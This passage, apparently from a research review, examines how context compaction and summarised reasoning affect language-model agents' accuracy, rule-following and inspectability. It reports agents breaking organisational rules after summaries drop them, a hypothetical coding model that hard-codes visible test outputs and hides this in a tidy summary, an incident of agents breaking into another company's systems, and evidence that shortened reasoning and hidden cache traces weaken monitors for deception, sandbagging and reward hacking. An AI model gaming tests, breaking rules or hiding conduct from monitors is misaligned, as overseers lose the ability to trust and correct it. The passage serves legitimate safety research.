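| Keep the last three turns | 41.2% ($0.04) | 59.6% ($0.06) | 55.4% ($0.10) |
| Summarise at 30% | 41.5% ($0.05) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 54.7% ($0.14) |
| SelfCompact | 46.4% ($0.07) | 63.9% ($0.08) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

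SelfCompact was the most accurate method for all three agents, and it cost about half as much as no compaction. The paper also claims that SelfCompact costs a fraction of what summarising at fixed points does, but it cost more for two of the agents.

The simpler methods did surprisingly well. Even deleting the entire history was better than never shortening it, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from clearing old material and making room for further searches. Summaries written at 30% of the window were no more useful than keeping the last three turns. Delethink and Accordion-Thinking were similarly close in mathematics.

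The criteria account for most of SelfCompact's advantage over fixed-point summaries. When GLM-4.7-Flash decided when to summarise without them, its average fell to 41.0%, about the same as summarising at 30%. With a small Qwen model on competition mathematics, removing the criteria reduced accuracy from 45.5% to 40.9%, again close to the 41.4% for summaries at fixed intervals. Untrained models apparently don't judge the right moment well unless told what to look for.

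SelfCompact's largest gain, 18.1 points, was also in mathematics, but that figure compares a model that used an average of 93,000 tokens per question with one that used 16,000. The gain on the same test was 7.4 points over fixed-interval summaries that used a similar number of tokens.

The mathematics tests also show that a summary can have unpredictable effects. Li, Zhang and colleagues had the small Qwen model summarise 12 times at fixed intervals and tracked its answers. Over all attempts, the answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. If the software had skipped the summary whenever the current answer was correct, accuracy would have been 52.9% instead of 41.4%. No real system could do this without knowing the answers, and some of the changes may come from fresh reasoning rather than lost information. Still, the result suggests that better timing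 could improve accuracy considerably.

### Why no summary is safe for every question

Even with perfect timing, a summary can leave out something the agent will need. Chai and colleagues give a simple argument for why no method of summarising can rule this out. Let H be a history and C(H) its summary. A summary is shorter than the history, so there are fewer possible summaries than possible histories, and some different histories must have the same summary:

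**H₁ ≠ H₂, but C(H₁) = C(H₂)**

If a later question has different correct answers for H₁ and H₂, the agent can't tell which answer to give, because it sees the same text in both cases and can't tell which history produced it.

For example, a user might mention early on that a contract ends on 31 March, then spend hours working with the agent on something else. In another conversation, identical except for this detail, the contract ends on 30 June. If the agent records only that the user has a contract to renew in both summaries, it can't fill in the date when the user later asks for a renewal letter.

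The argument doesn't show how often this happens. A good summariser can make it rare by keeping the details most likely to matter, and the agent may also be able to find a missing detail in a file. If the rest of the task is known in advance, the summary can be completely safe, as with the Sudoku program whose exact state was enough to continue. But an agent working with people can't know what they will ask next.

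One alternative is to keep the history outside the active context. KVMem, a system by Chai and colleagues, saves the keys and values of old text in ordinary computer memory or on disk. At each step, it selects the blocks that seem most relevant and loads them back. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 48.4% of the time with KVMem and 43.8% with compaction alone. The gain is modest, and KVMem can still select the wrong blocks, but it can correct the error at the next step because the original remains available.

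### How often compaction breaks a task

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses directly, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without compaction. Of these, 79 were web-search tasks, 96 were programming tasks and 25 were office-style tasks with files and tools.

For each task, the researchers took one successful attempt and stopped it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. One of twelve models then condensed the history into a summary about a tenth as long. The agent continued from this summary, with the original task and system prompt kept word for word in its context. It could take only as many further actions as the successful attempt had needed.

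Claude Opus 5 wrote the most useful summaries, but the agent completed only 68.5% of the tasks with them. The average for all twelve models was 56.7%, and the lowest was 46.0%. Averaged over the models, the agent completed 74% of the programming tasks, 43% of the search tasks and 32% of the office tasks.

Chen and colleagues also had the agent continue without a summary, to find out why performance dropped less on programming. The table shows accuracy by where they interrupted the task.

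| What the agent had | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Search: no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Programming: summary and edited files | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Programming: edited files only | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Programming: original files only | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |

In programming, the edited files preserve much of the agent's progress, and more of it as the work goes on. At the 25% point, the summary added nothing to what the agent could learn from the files. In search, almost everything the agent has learned is in the context, so a later interruption puts more at risk. Each column covers different tasks, but the researchers balanced the groups by length, and search and programming show opposite trends.

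The strict limit on actions probably makes compaction look worse than it would be in practice. In more than 90% of the failures, the agent ran out of actions and might have finished with a few more. Even an agent with its full history might sometimes need more steps than the successful attempt did. Running the agent with its full history under the same limit would show how much of the loss comes from compaction.

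The benchmark includes only tasks the agent could already solve, so it can't show the benefits of compaction for tasks that would otherwise overflow the context window. Its results therefore don't contradict those of SelfCompact, where agents did better with compaction than without it.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to look for six kinds of error in the summaries. The model first listed the information needed to continue each task, an average of 28 items, and then checked each summary against the list. Across all the summaries, 69% of the items were intact, 25% were missing and nearly 6% were distorted. The table shows how often each error appeared when the agent failed. In an early failure, the agent stopped with actions left but without a correct result.

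| Error in the summary | Early failures | Ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|
| An important fact is missing | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| A statement contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| An open question appears as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| A settled question is missing or open again | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Finished or remaining work is wrong | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| A goal or restriction is missing or different | 25.4% | 24.3% |

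The most common error in early failures is treating an open question as settled, which the paper calls premature commitment. If a search agent's summary presents a promising but unchecked candidate as the answer, the agent has less reason to check it. Missing facts more often lead to wasted effort. Among failed attempts, agents repeated completed work 18 points more often when the summary lacked an important fact.

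These figures describe only failed attempts, and successful attempts may have had many of the same errors, so the figures don't prove that the errors caused the failures. GPT-5.6-Sol, which did the labelling, was also one of the twelve summarising models, although it was not told which model had written each summary. The researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand.

Summarising can also correct an agent's mistakes. In one search task, the agent had spent 145 rounds looking for an article about an unnamed critic without noticing that the article had appeared in its search results. GPT-5.6-Sol found it while writing the summary and marked it as unconfirmed. The agent then checked it and finished in three actions, compared with 49 in the original attempt. Qwen 3.7 Plus, summarising the same history, repeated a claim from spam pages that the critic's name had seven letters, although the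 critic was Chinua Achebe, whose surname has six. The agent still found the answer but needed 17 actions.

### When the summary drops a rule

CompAct-Bench keeps the original task and system prompt intact, but users and organisations often give an agent rules in ordinary messages or documents, which compaction can remove. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens to such rules with seven models and nine tasks. In one task, the agent has a rule against sending email outside the company. After a lot of ordinary work, someone asks it to email an external lawyer.

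No model broke a rule that was still in context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of attempts, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. When given no rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time. In a further test, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

Omitting the rule from the summary almost certainly caused the violations. The models broke a rule 38% of the time when it was missing from the summary, and never when it was included. Chen tested this directly by editing summaries. Removing the rule led GLM-5.1 to break it in 60% of attempts, and putting it back reduced this to 0%. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of attempts with its own summaries but in 53% with DeepSeek-V4's.

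Violations of rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, rose the most, from 0% to 50%. For actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database, the increase was only 6 percentage points. An agent could therefore pass a standard safety test after compaction and still break its organisation's rules.

The summaries in these tests were very short, which probably made them lose more rules. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. Products that allow summaries of a thousand tokens or more may lose rules less often, but a summary can still omit a rule if it covers only the current task.

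Software can preserve rules that fit in a sentence or two by storing them outside the summary and adding them back word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions, so the reminder did not make them overly cautious. Developers can add such rules back during the pause in Anthropic's compaction. Expectations that a user never states as a rule are harder to protect this way.

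### Why agents lose more than mathematics models

After RL, summarised reasoning came close to full-context accuracy in mathematics. The results for agents are worse, partly because their summaries have to cover more text relative to their length. Summaries were 10% of the original length in CompAct-Bench and about 1% in Composer's Doom example, compared with about 17% in Memento.

A more basic difference is where the information comes from. A model that loses an equation in a mathematics problem can usually derive it again from the question. Tool results and user messages give an agent facts that it cannot derive from the original task, such as the date on a contract.

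The models in the agent tests also had less training for the task. In CompAct-Bench, one model wrote the summary and a different one continued, without the joint training used in Accordion-Thinking and InftyThink+. *Governance Decay* also used existing models without further training. Composer's results suggest that training would help agents too, though half of the error from compaction remained.

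Agents can also rely less on their summaries by saving important information elsewhere, as the programming results in CompAct-Bench suggest. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, encourages this. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, Inspect compacts by default when the context window is 90% full. If the agent has a memory tool, Inspect first warns the agent to save what it needs.

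## What the cache carries that the summary text does not

Compaction usually carries forward only the text of a summary, and InftyThink and Accordion-Thinking do the same. Memento's in-place eviction also keeps the summary's cache entries, which can hold information from the summarised block that is missing from the summary's text.

### How a deleted block leaves traces

A token's key and value in the first layer reflect only the token itself, but each round of attention adds information from earlier text. When the vector for "56" in the summary "b+7 | 56" reaches the last of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, it has been through 35 rounds, each of which could draw on the algebra in the first block.

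The model also attends to the first summary while writing the second block, so the new tokens can carry traces of the first block after it has left the cache. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) calculates how far information could travel this way when each layer sees only the latest W tokens. After L layers, a token can depend on text up to L(W − 1) tokens back, which is 18,396 tokens for 36 layers and a window of 512. This is the maximum distance, and the formula does not show that any useful information gets that far.

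The cache has plenty of room for such traces. An average Memento summary has 194 tokens, or about 600 characters, but its keys and values in Qwen3-8B take up 28.6 MB. A rebuilt cache is just as large, but it contains only what follows from the text of the question and the summaries.

### Recomputing the cache without the block

Kontonis and colleagues tested whether the traces matter by running the Memento version of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 with one change:

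1. The model writes a block and its summary as usual, with the block visible.
2. The software discards the whole cache.
3. The model processes the question and all the summaries so far, and computes new keys and values without seeing any block.
4. It writes the next block from this new cache, and the cycle repeats.

Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The first figure comes from 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems and the second from only 8. Even so, random variation between attempts adds a standard error of about three points at most, so the 15-point drop is too large to be noise.

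The recomputation doesn't change the summary's words, so at first the two versions differ only in their vectors. Their texts then diverge because the model writes its next block from a different cache. A weaker second block can lead to a weaker second summary, and the 15 points include all such knock-on effects.

They probably also include the effect of giving the model caches unlike those it was trained on. During Memento's masked training stage, the summary's tokens could always attend to their block, so the model learned to continue from vectors that contained traces of the block, never from recomputed ones. Training a copy of the model on recomputed caches would show how much of the loss remains.

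Kontonis and colleagues did not train such a copy or compare Memento under matched conditions with the methods that rebuild from text, which use different data, cut points, training and software. Their claim that the traces explain why Memento outperforms those methods therefore goes further than the evidence. The test does show that this particular model relies on something in the vectors.

Carrying only text forward does not always cause a 15-point drop. Accordion-Thinking's models, which are trained with rebuilt contexts, match full-context reasoning after RL, at least on problems that need few summaries.

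Which tokens the model can attend to while it computes a cache also matters outside summarised reasoning. *EASE-KV* (2026) compared two caches of stored facts with the same tokens in the same positions. Accuracy was 25 points lower with the cache computed without attention from each fact to the earlier ones.

### A passcode in a deleted block

Kontonis and colleagues also looked for specific information in the vectors. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of reasoning traces from AIME 2025 problems. They then ran the traces through the model, hiding each block after its summary, and saved the summaries' keys and values. The text of the summaries was unrelated to the passcode.

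They then trained a probe, a small separate neural network, to predict each digit from the saved vectors. They used 15,000 samples per model. No passcode in the test samples appeared in training, so the probe could not succeed by memorising whole codes. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

| Summary given to the probe | Could its tokens attend to the passcode? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
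| First | No, the passcode comes later | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Second | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | No, its block is already hidden | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The first summary is the control. A token cannot attend to later text, so these vectors cannot contain the passcode. A high score here would have meant the probe was exploiting some flaw in the test. The probe scored close to chance, so the digits it found in the other summaries came from the block.

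The result for the third summary shows that information can pass from one summary to the next after the block is gone, though the signal is much weaker. If the probe's errors on the five digits were independent, it would recover Qwen3-8B's full passcode from about 12% of second summaries and about one in 700 third summaries.

The signal is also stronger in deeper layers. In Qwen3-8B's fourth layer, the probe recovered 51.6% of digits from the second summary but only 10.8% from the third. In the last layer, it recovered 64.9% and 26.5% from the second and third summaries. This fits the way attention works, since information about the passcode can reach the second summary in one step but needs at least two steps in successive layers to reach the third, and few layers come before the fourth.

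### Is the leak built in?

Kontonis and colleagues repeated the test on a four-layer transformer with 810,000 parameters to check whether large-scale training causes the leak. Its texts had ten blocks, each with five random digits followed by a three-digit running total, which presumably served as the summary. The last-layer probe recovered 26.2% of a hidden block's digits one block later, 21.4% two blocks later and about 13% seven blocks later.

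As training continued, the model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%, while the leak stayed between 17% and 19%. The paper concludes that the leak comes from the architecture rather than from training. In a blog post, Kontonis and colleagues call it "architecturally unavoidable".

The weakest signals in this test may come from the running total alone, since it depends on the digits. Someone who knows only the total of 15 random digits can guess any one of them correctly about 13% of the time, and the probe scored 13.1% in the first layer, where the vectors contain only the visible tokens. The stronger signals in later layers are too large to explain this way.

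The constant leak is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model could already do most of its task at the first checkpoint. The leak did not grow with further training, but testing an untrained copy would show whether the leak was there from the start. The architecture provides a path for the information, but how much gets through could still depend on what the model has learned.

DeLise and Cromelin found large differences between models that had no special training for this. They gave each model a secret code, followed by filler text, and kept only the latest 512 cache entries. The model then had to pick the code from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy as soon as the code was out of reach and eight tokens later.

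| Model | Code just out of reach | Eight tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% |

When the researchers recomputed the cache from the last 512 tokens of text, accuracy was generally near chance once the code was no longer in that text. The two most successful models were originally designed with sliding-window attention, which may have trained them to pass information forward. They also differ from the others in size and training, so the comparison can't confirm this.

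### Information that is present but unused

The secret-code test measures whether a model can use the traces. The passcode probe does not measure this, because the probe is a separate network trained to read the passcode, and the passcode was irrelevant to the mathematics problem. The recomputation test shows that Memento uses something in the vectors, but not what it uses.

In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) measured both whether information is present in the cache and whether the model uses it, working with ordinary models. In a typical example, one sentence sets register S to "online" and a later one states that register M mirrors S. They deleted the first sentence's cache entries and asked for the state of M. With Qwen3-8B, changing the deleted sentence changed the answer in 99 pairs of examples, and in all 99 the answers matched the deleted values.

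However, the models were much less reliable at using the information than probes were at recovering it. The researchers tried sixteen wordings for the later sentence, such as "mirrors" and "is synchronized with". A probe recovered the state at least 99% of the time with every wording, while the models answered correctly between 39% and 98% of the time. With three-digit numbers, a probe could read the first digit in 45% to 76% of cases, but the models never gave the whole number correctly in 192 attempts. Memento's vectors could therefore contain a passcode that the model can't report.

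Cai and Cai also looked for the effect in long, real conversations, but later remarks carried no detectable information about a withheld fact. Memento's summaries may carry more because the model writes them directly after the block and is trained to continue from them.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) provides direct evidence that models act on such traces when making simple decisions. Li gave models a rule that an order may be cancelled only if its status is "pending". When Li changed the status to "shipped" and updated only that field's cache entries, the models still acted on the old status. The decision was already stored in the vectors of later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. When Li replaced those vectors with ones from the opposite case, the models acted on the replacements, even though these contradicted the status still in context.

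Reasoning before answering reduced this effect. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first, it reread the status, and updating that one field was enough to correct its decision. A Memento model cannot reread a deleted block, so it cannot check what it retains this way.

### Two records of the model's state

When the cache is rebuilt from text, the question and the summaries are a complete record of what the model carries into the next block. Someone who doubts a summary can edit it, restart the model and see what changes. In the number-base problem, they could remove 49 from the list of valid bases and check whether the model corrects the list.

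A complete text can still be hard to interpret. RL rewards any summary that leads to a correct answer, even if it works for reasons a reader would not recognise. A model might learn to list its highest-confidence result first, and readers would see the order without knowing that it meant anything.

With in-place eviction, the summaries are only part of the record. An operator who also saves the deleted blocks and the times of the deletions can recompute the cache from the complete text. This reproduces the model's state, but the text does not show which details of a block still affect it. Editing a summary is also a less useful test here, because the model has to compute new vectors for the edited words. If it does so without the block, the edit removes the block's traces along with the original wording.

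A fact missing from a summary may still affect the answer. This matters most when someone deletes text because it is wrong, private or malicious. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) describes an informal test in which a prompt contained a person's name followed by a passage that did not mention it. The researchers saved only the passage's cache entries and reused them in a new prompt. The model reproduced 35 of the 100 names tested.

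In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that removing such an influence exactly means recomputing every token after the deleted text. They trained a method that needs less computation, replacing the deleted entries with vectors designed to cancel the influence. It worked nearly as well as recomputing on the kinds of task used in training. For Memento, exact removal would mean recomputing the summaries, which lowered its AIME 2024 score by 15 points.

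RL could widen the gap between the cache and the summary text. If the cache is rebuilt from the text, RL discourages summaries that omit necessary facts. If earlier tokens are evicted in place, the remaining vectors may make up for the missing words, so RL puts less pressure on the model to write them. Kontonis and colleagues say they do not yet know how much RL could strengthen this hidden channel. Running the recomputation test before and after RL would show whether the model comes to rely on it more.

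## Whether the summaries help people inspect the reasoning

When a model rebuilds its cache from text, it carries forward only the question and the summaries, but these can still be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. Suppose a coding model can see three of the tests for its program. In one block it fails to find a general method, so it writes code that recognises the three test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Its summary reads "Function written. All three visible tests pass. Next: add comments."

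How good this summary is depends on what the reader wants from it:

- **Can a reader follow it?** Yes, it is short and plain.
- **Does it match the block?** Yes, both statements about the program are true.
- **Does it include what mattered?** It has everything the model needs to add the comments, but not what a user needs to judge the program.
- **Does it reveal conduct the reader should know about?** No, it leaves out that the program works only on the tests.

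Most of the published evidence is about readability and completeness, and most of it comes from other language models acting as judges.

### Checks by people and by models

Yang and colleagues say Accordion-Thinking's summaries make the model's thinking transparent and readable. To test this, two annotators examined 20 randomly chosen summaries from the 7-billion-parameter model after mixed RL. They found that one left out critical information from its block. With such a small sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25% (95% confidence interval).

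DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged 1,000 samples and failed 15 of them (1.5%). The larger sample narrows the interval to about 0.8–2.5%, but that interval accounts only for sampling error. The judge applied a lenient standard for how much a summary had to cover. DeepSeek-V3.2 had also written the summaries used to train the model, so it may have passed summaries with omissions it would have made. The published failure rate combines its checks for completeness and readability.

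Even a low failure rate adds up over a whole answer. If each answer has four summaries and failures are independent, 19% of answers would contain at least one faulty summary at a 5% failure rate, and 6% would at a 1.5% rate.

The annotators also had an advantage over most readers, because they could compare each summary with its block. Yang and colleagues did not test whether someone who reads only the summaries to save time could find a mistake, work out what the model had done, or finish sooner than with the full reasoning.

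Kontonis and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score Memento's training summaries for fidelity, meaning whether a summary could replace its block of reasoning. They also had it score usefulness from 0 to 5, meaning whether a summary would help to solve the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2's summaries scored lower than the revised GPT-5 summaries for fidelity but almost the same for usefulness (4.32 against 4.33).

Kontonis and colleagues attribute most of DeepSeek's lower fidelity to reworded formulas, so the lower score may not mean that much was missing. Fidelity and usefulness are still different measures, since a summary that omits a failed attempt can be just as useful for reaching the solution. The judge of usefulness could also see the final solution. The paper reports both scores only for the training data, not for the summaries its trained models write.

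Summaries of long blocks could be harder to keep complete, because a summary's length barely changes with the length of the block. On competition mathematics, a typical block is 9 to 27 times as long as its summary. During RL, blocks could reach 7,000 tokens. A summary of 194 tokens, the average in the training data, would be less than 3% as long as the 7,000-token block it replaced.

### What the training prompts select

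The instructions behind the training summaries were written to help a model finish a problem. They also affect what a later reader will find.

| Prompt | What it asks for | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Accordion-Thinking | Every definition, assumption, derivation and result, in the style of the final solution | Depending on the original reasoning for any context |
| InftyThink+ | Steps and conclusions that helped to solve the problem, in order | The final answer, and anything not in the reasoning |
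| Memento, summariser | All relevant facts, including important rejected attempts | New reasoning or repaired mistakes |
| Memento, judge | Exact formulas, values, named methods and the results of checks | Wrong intermediate steps and narrative about the process |

Accordion-Thinking's prompt allows the summariser to copy from the final solution, except when it describes a check. The prompt does not penalise leaving out a failed approach.

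DeepSeek also wrote these summaries with the whole response available, including which ideas worked. A model trained on them has to summarise its reasoning before the response is finished, so it may learn to write up provisional results in the confident style of a finished solution.

InftyThink+ has a related problem. Yan and colleagues ask the summariser for the steps that "helped to ultimately solve the problem", but it receives only the previous summary and the current block, so it has to predict which steps will help.

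Memento's summariser is instructed to keep important rejected attempts, but its judge is instructed to give a point for leaving out wrong intermediate steps and take one away for narrative about the process. A summary that includes rejected attempts could lose both points and still reach the pass mark of 8. But if it fails for other reasons, the revision is likely to focus more on findings and less on the search.

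One of Yang and colleagues' examples can show what this kind of tidying might remove. The problem is to count the ways of filling a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. If the top row is a, b, c, the digits in each column must add up to 9, so the bottom row is 9 − a, 9 − b, 9 − c. The three column numbers then add up to 9(a + b + c) + 27. Setting this equal to 99 gives a + b + c = 8, which has 45 solutions.

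Yang and colleagues use the problem to show how summaries join up into a readable solution. Now imagine a model that reaches the same solution by a less respectable route:

| What happens in the block | In a summary styled as a solution? |
|---|---|
| The model lists grids by hand and counts 44 | No |
| It recalls seeing the problem before, with the answer 45 | No |
| It looks for an argument that gives 45 | No |
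| It finds that the digits in each column add up to 9 | Yes |
| It derives a + b + c = 8 and counts 45 solutions | Yes |

Every statement in the summary is true and the proof is valid, so someone who only wants the solution loses nothing. But someone testing whether the model can solve unfamiliar problems would draw the wrong conclusion.

Memento's published traces contain a real but milder example. A question from GPQA-Diamond asks which of four experiments would not show a drug's effect on mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. In its first block, Qwen3-32B seems unsure about a stain and infers that it "must be a mitochondrial stain". In the second, it writes "I think" before identifying a dye. The summaries state both identifications as facts, although they mark the model's choice of answer as tentative at first.

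When these summaries leave out the model's doubts, a reader cannot tell which facts to check. The omission can also mislead the model itself. In CompAct-Bench, the most common error when agents failed early was presenting an open question as settled.

A summary can include the model's changes of approach without reducing accuracy. In the iterated-summarisation study, summaries that described these changes gave the highest accuracy, though their lead over plain summaries was small. A developer who wants a better record for readers could therefore ask for failed approaches and levels of confidence, then measure whether accuracy falls.

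### Summaries that suit their own reader

Prompts determine only the initial form of the summaries. RL then changes them according to whether the same model can continue reasoning from them. This could make the summaries more complete, or it could make them suit that model in ways other readers would miss.

Yan and colleagues tested this by replacing the summaries of their 1.5-billion-parameter model with ones from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary instruction-following model.

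| Training | Who wrote the summaries | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | The reasoning model | 29.48% | 27.92% | 71.64% |
| Before RL | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.40% | 28.75% | 73.75% |
| After RL | The reasoning model | 50.94% | 35.83% | 85.86% |
| After RL | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.42% | 33.63% | 84.62% |

The other model's summaries raised accuracy on all three tests before RL and lowered it on all three after RL, though some of these differences are small. On AIME 2024, the gain before RL was 2.9 points and the loss after RL was 2.5 points.

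Yan and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model to write more effective summaries. This may mean that their content improved, since RL discourages omitting necessary facts. The model's own summaries were also the weaker ones to begin with, so they had room to improve.

The wording may instead have become better suited to its reader, with ordering or notation unfamiliar to the instruction-following model. The instruction-following model also wrote the summaries used for supervised fine-tuning, so the reasoning model had learned that style before RL, and RL may then have moved it away from that style.

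In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the trained model's summaries from each of the first four rounds to the original DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which continued from them in its usual way. The original model did clearly worse than the trained model and gained less from later summaries, with almost no further gains after the second round.

This result doesn't show that only the trained model can understand the summaries. The original model had no RL and no practice in continuing from summaries, so it would probably do worse even with perfect ones. Later rounds also contain a larger share of hard problems, because the easy ones are already finished. The original model did solve some extra problems when given the summaries, so another reader can use at least part of what they contain.

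The swap test also limits how much private wording could matter here, since replacing every summary lowered the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by only 2.5 points. If the outside summaries would otherwise have raised accuracy by 2.9 points, as they did before RL, the effect of wording might be as large as 5.4 points. Either way, most of the model's 51% accuracy doesn't depend on its own phrasing. However, the model used only about three rounds during training, and longer chains would give it more opportunities to develop private wording.

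Better content and better-fitted wording probably both contribute. To separate them, researchers could paraphrase the trained model's summaries without changing any facts, and reorder the facts in some of them. If accuracy fell, the wording or order would be carrying information that a human reader would probably overlook.

### Monitoring shortened reasoning

Many developers and researchers want to read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing. A monitor, another model that flags suspicious reasoning, would do most of this reading. One reason for the interest, described in *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's own analysis indicated that such a monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

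Full chains of thought are also incomplete. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models leave out what influenced them, justify decisions afterwards and fail to mention reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test). Summaries therefore have to be compared with full chains of thought that already have gaps.

Both papers measure how monitoring changes when reasoning gets shorter. They study ordinary chains of thought that researchers shortened by training or rewriting, not models that summarise blocks of their reasoning and continue without the original blocks.

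Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a reward that favoured short reasoning when the answer was correct. GPT-5.6-Luna then scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two measures:

- **Coverage:** whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final output.
- **Legibility:** whether a person can understand it without help.

The monitorability score is the geometric mean of coverage and legibility, √(coverage × legibility), so a low score on either measure pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, a complete but barely legible chain that scores 4 for coverage and 1 for legibility gets 2 instead of 2.5.

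Training for brevity lowered the model's score on all three tests. Anwar and colleagues then trained the model again to make its reasoning more informative, and measured how much of the lost score they recovered and how much of the token savings they kept.

| Test | Original score | After training for brevity | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
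| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Recovering 56.3% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond corresponds to a score of about 3.66. The model was trained only on GPQA questions, which may be why it recovered less on the other tests. Still, the results show that much of the lost information can be recovered without restoring most of the lost length, and that some short chains of thought are much more informative than others.

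The second round of training doesn't ask a monitor for its opinion. For each question, the model produces several pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for a pair is based on

**log p(o | question, z) − log(average of p(o | question, z′) over all the reasoning texts z′ in the group)**

divided by the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other attempts' reasoning. The average is 0.35, so the difference is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If all four texts were equally vague and gave the output the same probability, the difference would be zero. The reward therefore favours reasoning that shows which output is coming.

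A model could increase this reward by inventing a private code between its reasoning and its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise changes in what the model outputs after a given piece of reasoning. A similar penalty might help keep the meaning of summaries stable during RL, but nobody has reported testing it on a model that discards its blocks.

The coverage score measures whether the text contains the reasoning behind the output, which is close to measuring whether a summary includes what mattered. But a high score does not prove that a monitor would catch misconduct.

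Yan, Zhu and colleagues tested misconduct more directly. Their monitor, OwlSight, is a 4-billion-parameter model that receives a description of a behaviour and predicts whether it shaped the reasoning. The description can be specific, such as leaking an email password, or broad, such as leaking private information. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears, so a monitor that gets 83% right on both would score about 69 out of 100.

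For one test, they rewrote finished chains of thought to remove redundant text while keeping the answers and the main logical steps.

| Behaviour | Specific description, original → shortened | Broad description, original → shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) | 96.8 → 93.9 | 87.5 → 86.6 |
| Hallucination | 89.1 → 89.0 | 82.8 → 82.2 |
| Leaking private information | 75.4 → 68.5 | 64.5 → 57.0 |
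| Deception | 48.7 → 41.6 | 46.1 → 36.8 |
| Average of all 11 categories | 69.6 → 65.5 | 66.8 → 60.8 |

The paper describes performance as largely preserved, and the averages support that. If the monitor were equally good at flagging and clearing, the broad-description average would mean that its success rate at each fell from about 82% to 78%.

The losses are uneven, however. In the seven of eleven categories for which the main results show scores after shortening, broad-description scores fell by an average of 2.6 points. The overall averages imply an average fall of about 12 points in the other four, which are reward hacking, sabotage, sycophancy (giving in to outside pressure) and the choice of reasoning method. A clue to misconduct can be a passing remark that adds nothing to the answer, so it is easily cut as redundant.

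Summaries could make the reasoning easier or harder to inspect than these rewritten texts do. A summarising model relies on its summaries to continue, so dropping important steps could hurt its later reasoning. But it compresses much more than removing repetition would require, and RL can change what it writes.

The papers on InftyThink+, Accordion-Thinking and Memento do not test their models for misconduct. The closest result is from *Governance Decay*, which found that agents broke rules that compaction had dropped, but it did not test whether summaries reveal such violations. Researchers could test this directly with the coding example by giving a monitor the same attempts as full blocks, as summaries alone and as final programs alone, then comparing how often it notices the cheating.

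### Reading the summaries, the blocks or both

The clearest advantage of summaries for a human reader is that they are shorter. An average trace in Memento's training data has about 10,900 tokens of reasoning and 1,850 tokens of summaries, which in ordinary English would be roughly 8,000 and 1,400 words. Few people would read the full reasoning behind every answer, but they might read the summaries for an important one.

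The summaries do more than explain the reasoning, because later blocks depend on them. If the system rebuilds its cache from text, a plan that runs over several blocks is difficult to omit from the summaries. An agent that intends to switch off a log at the end of its task would have to write that intention down or form it again later. Memento gives a weaker guarantee, because the summaries' cache entries also carry traces of the deleted blocks.

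A summary can omit conduct that begins and ends within one block without affecting later work. In the coding example, the model never has to remember why it recognised the three inputs, because the program already exists. RL won't correct the omission if the shortcut earns the reward. The pressure to include what later work needs is therefore a reason to trust summaries about intermediate results, but much less reason to trust them about misconduct.

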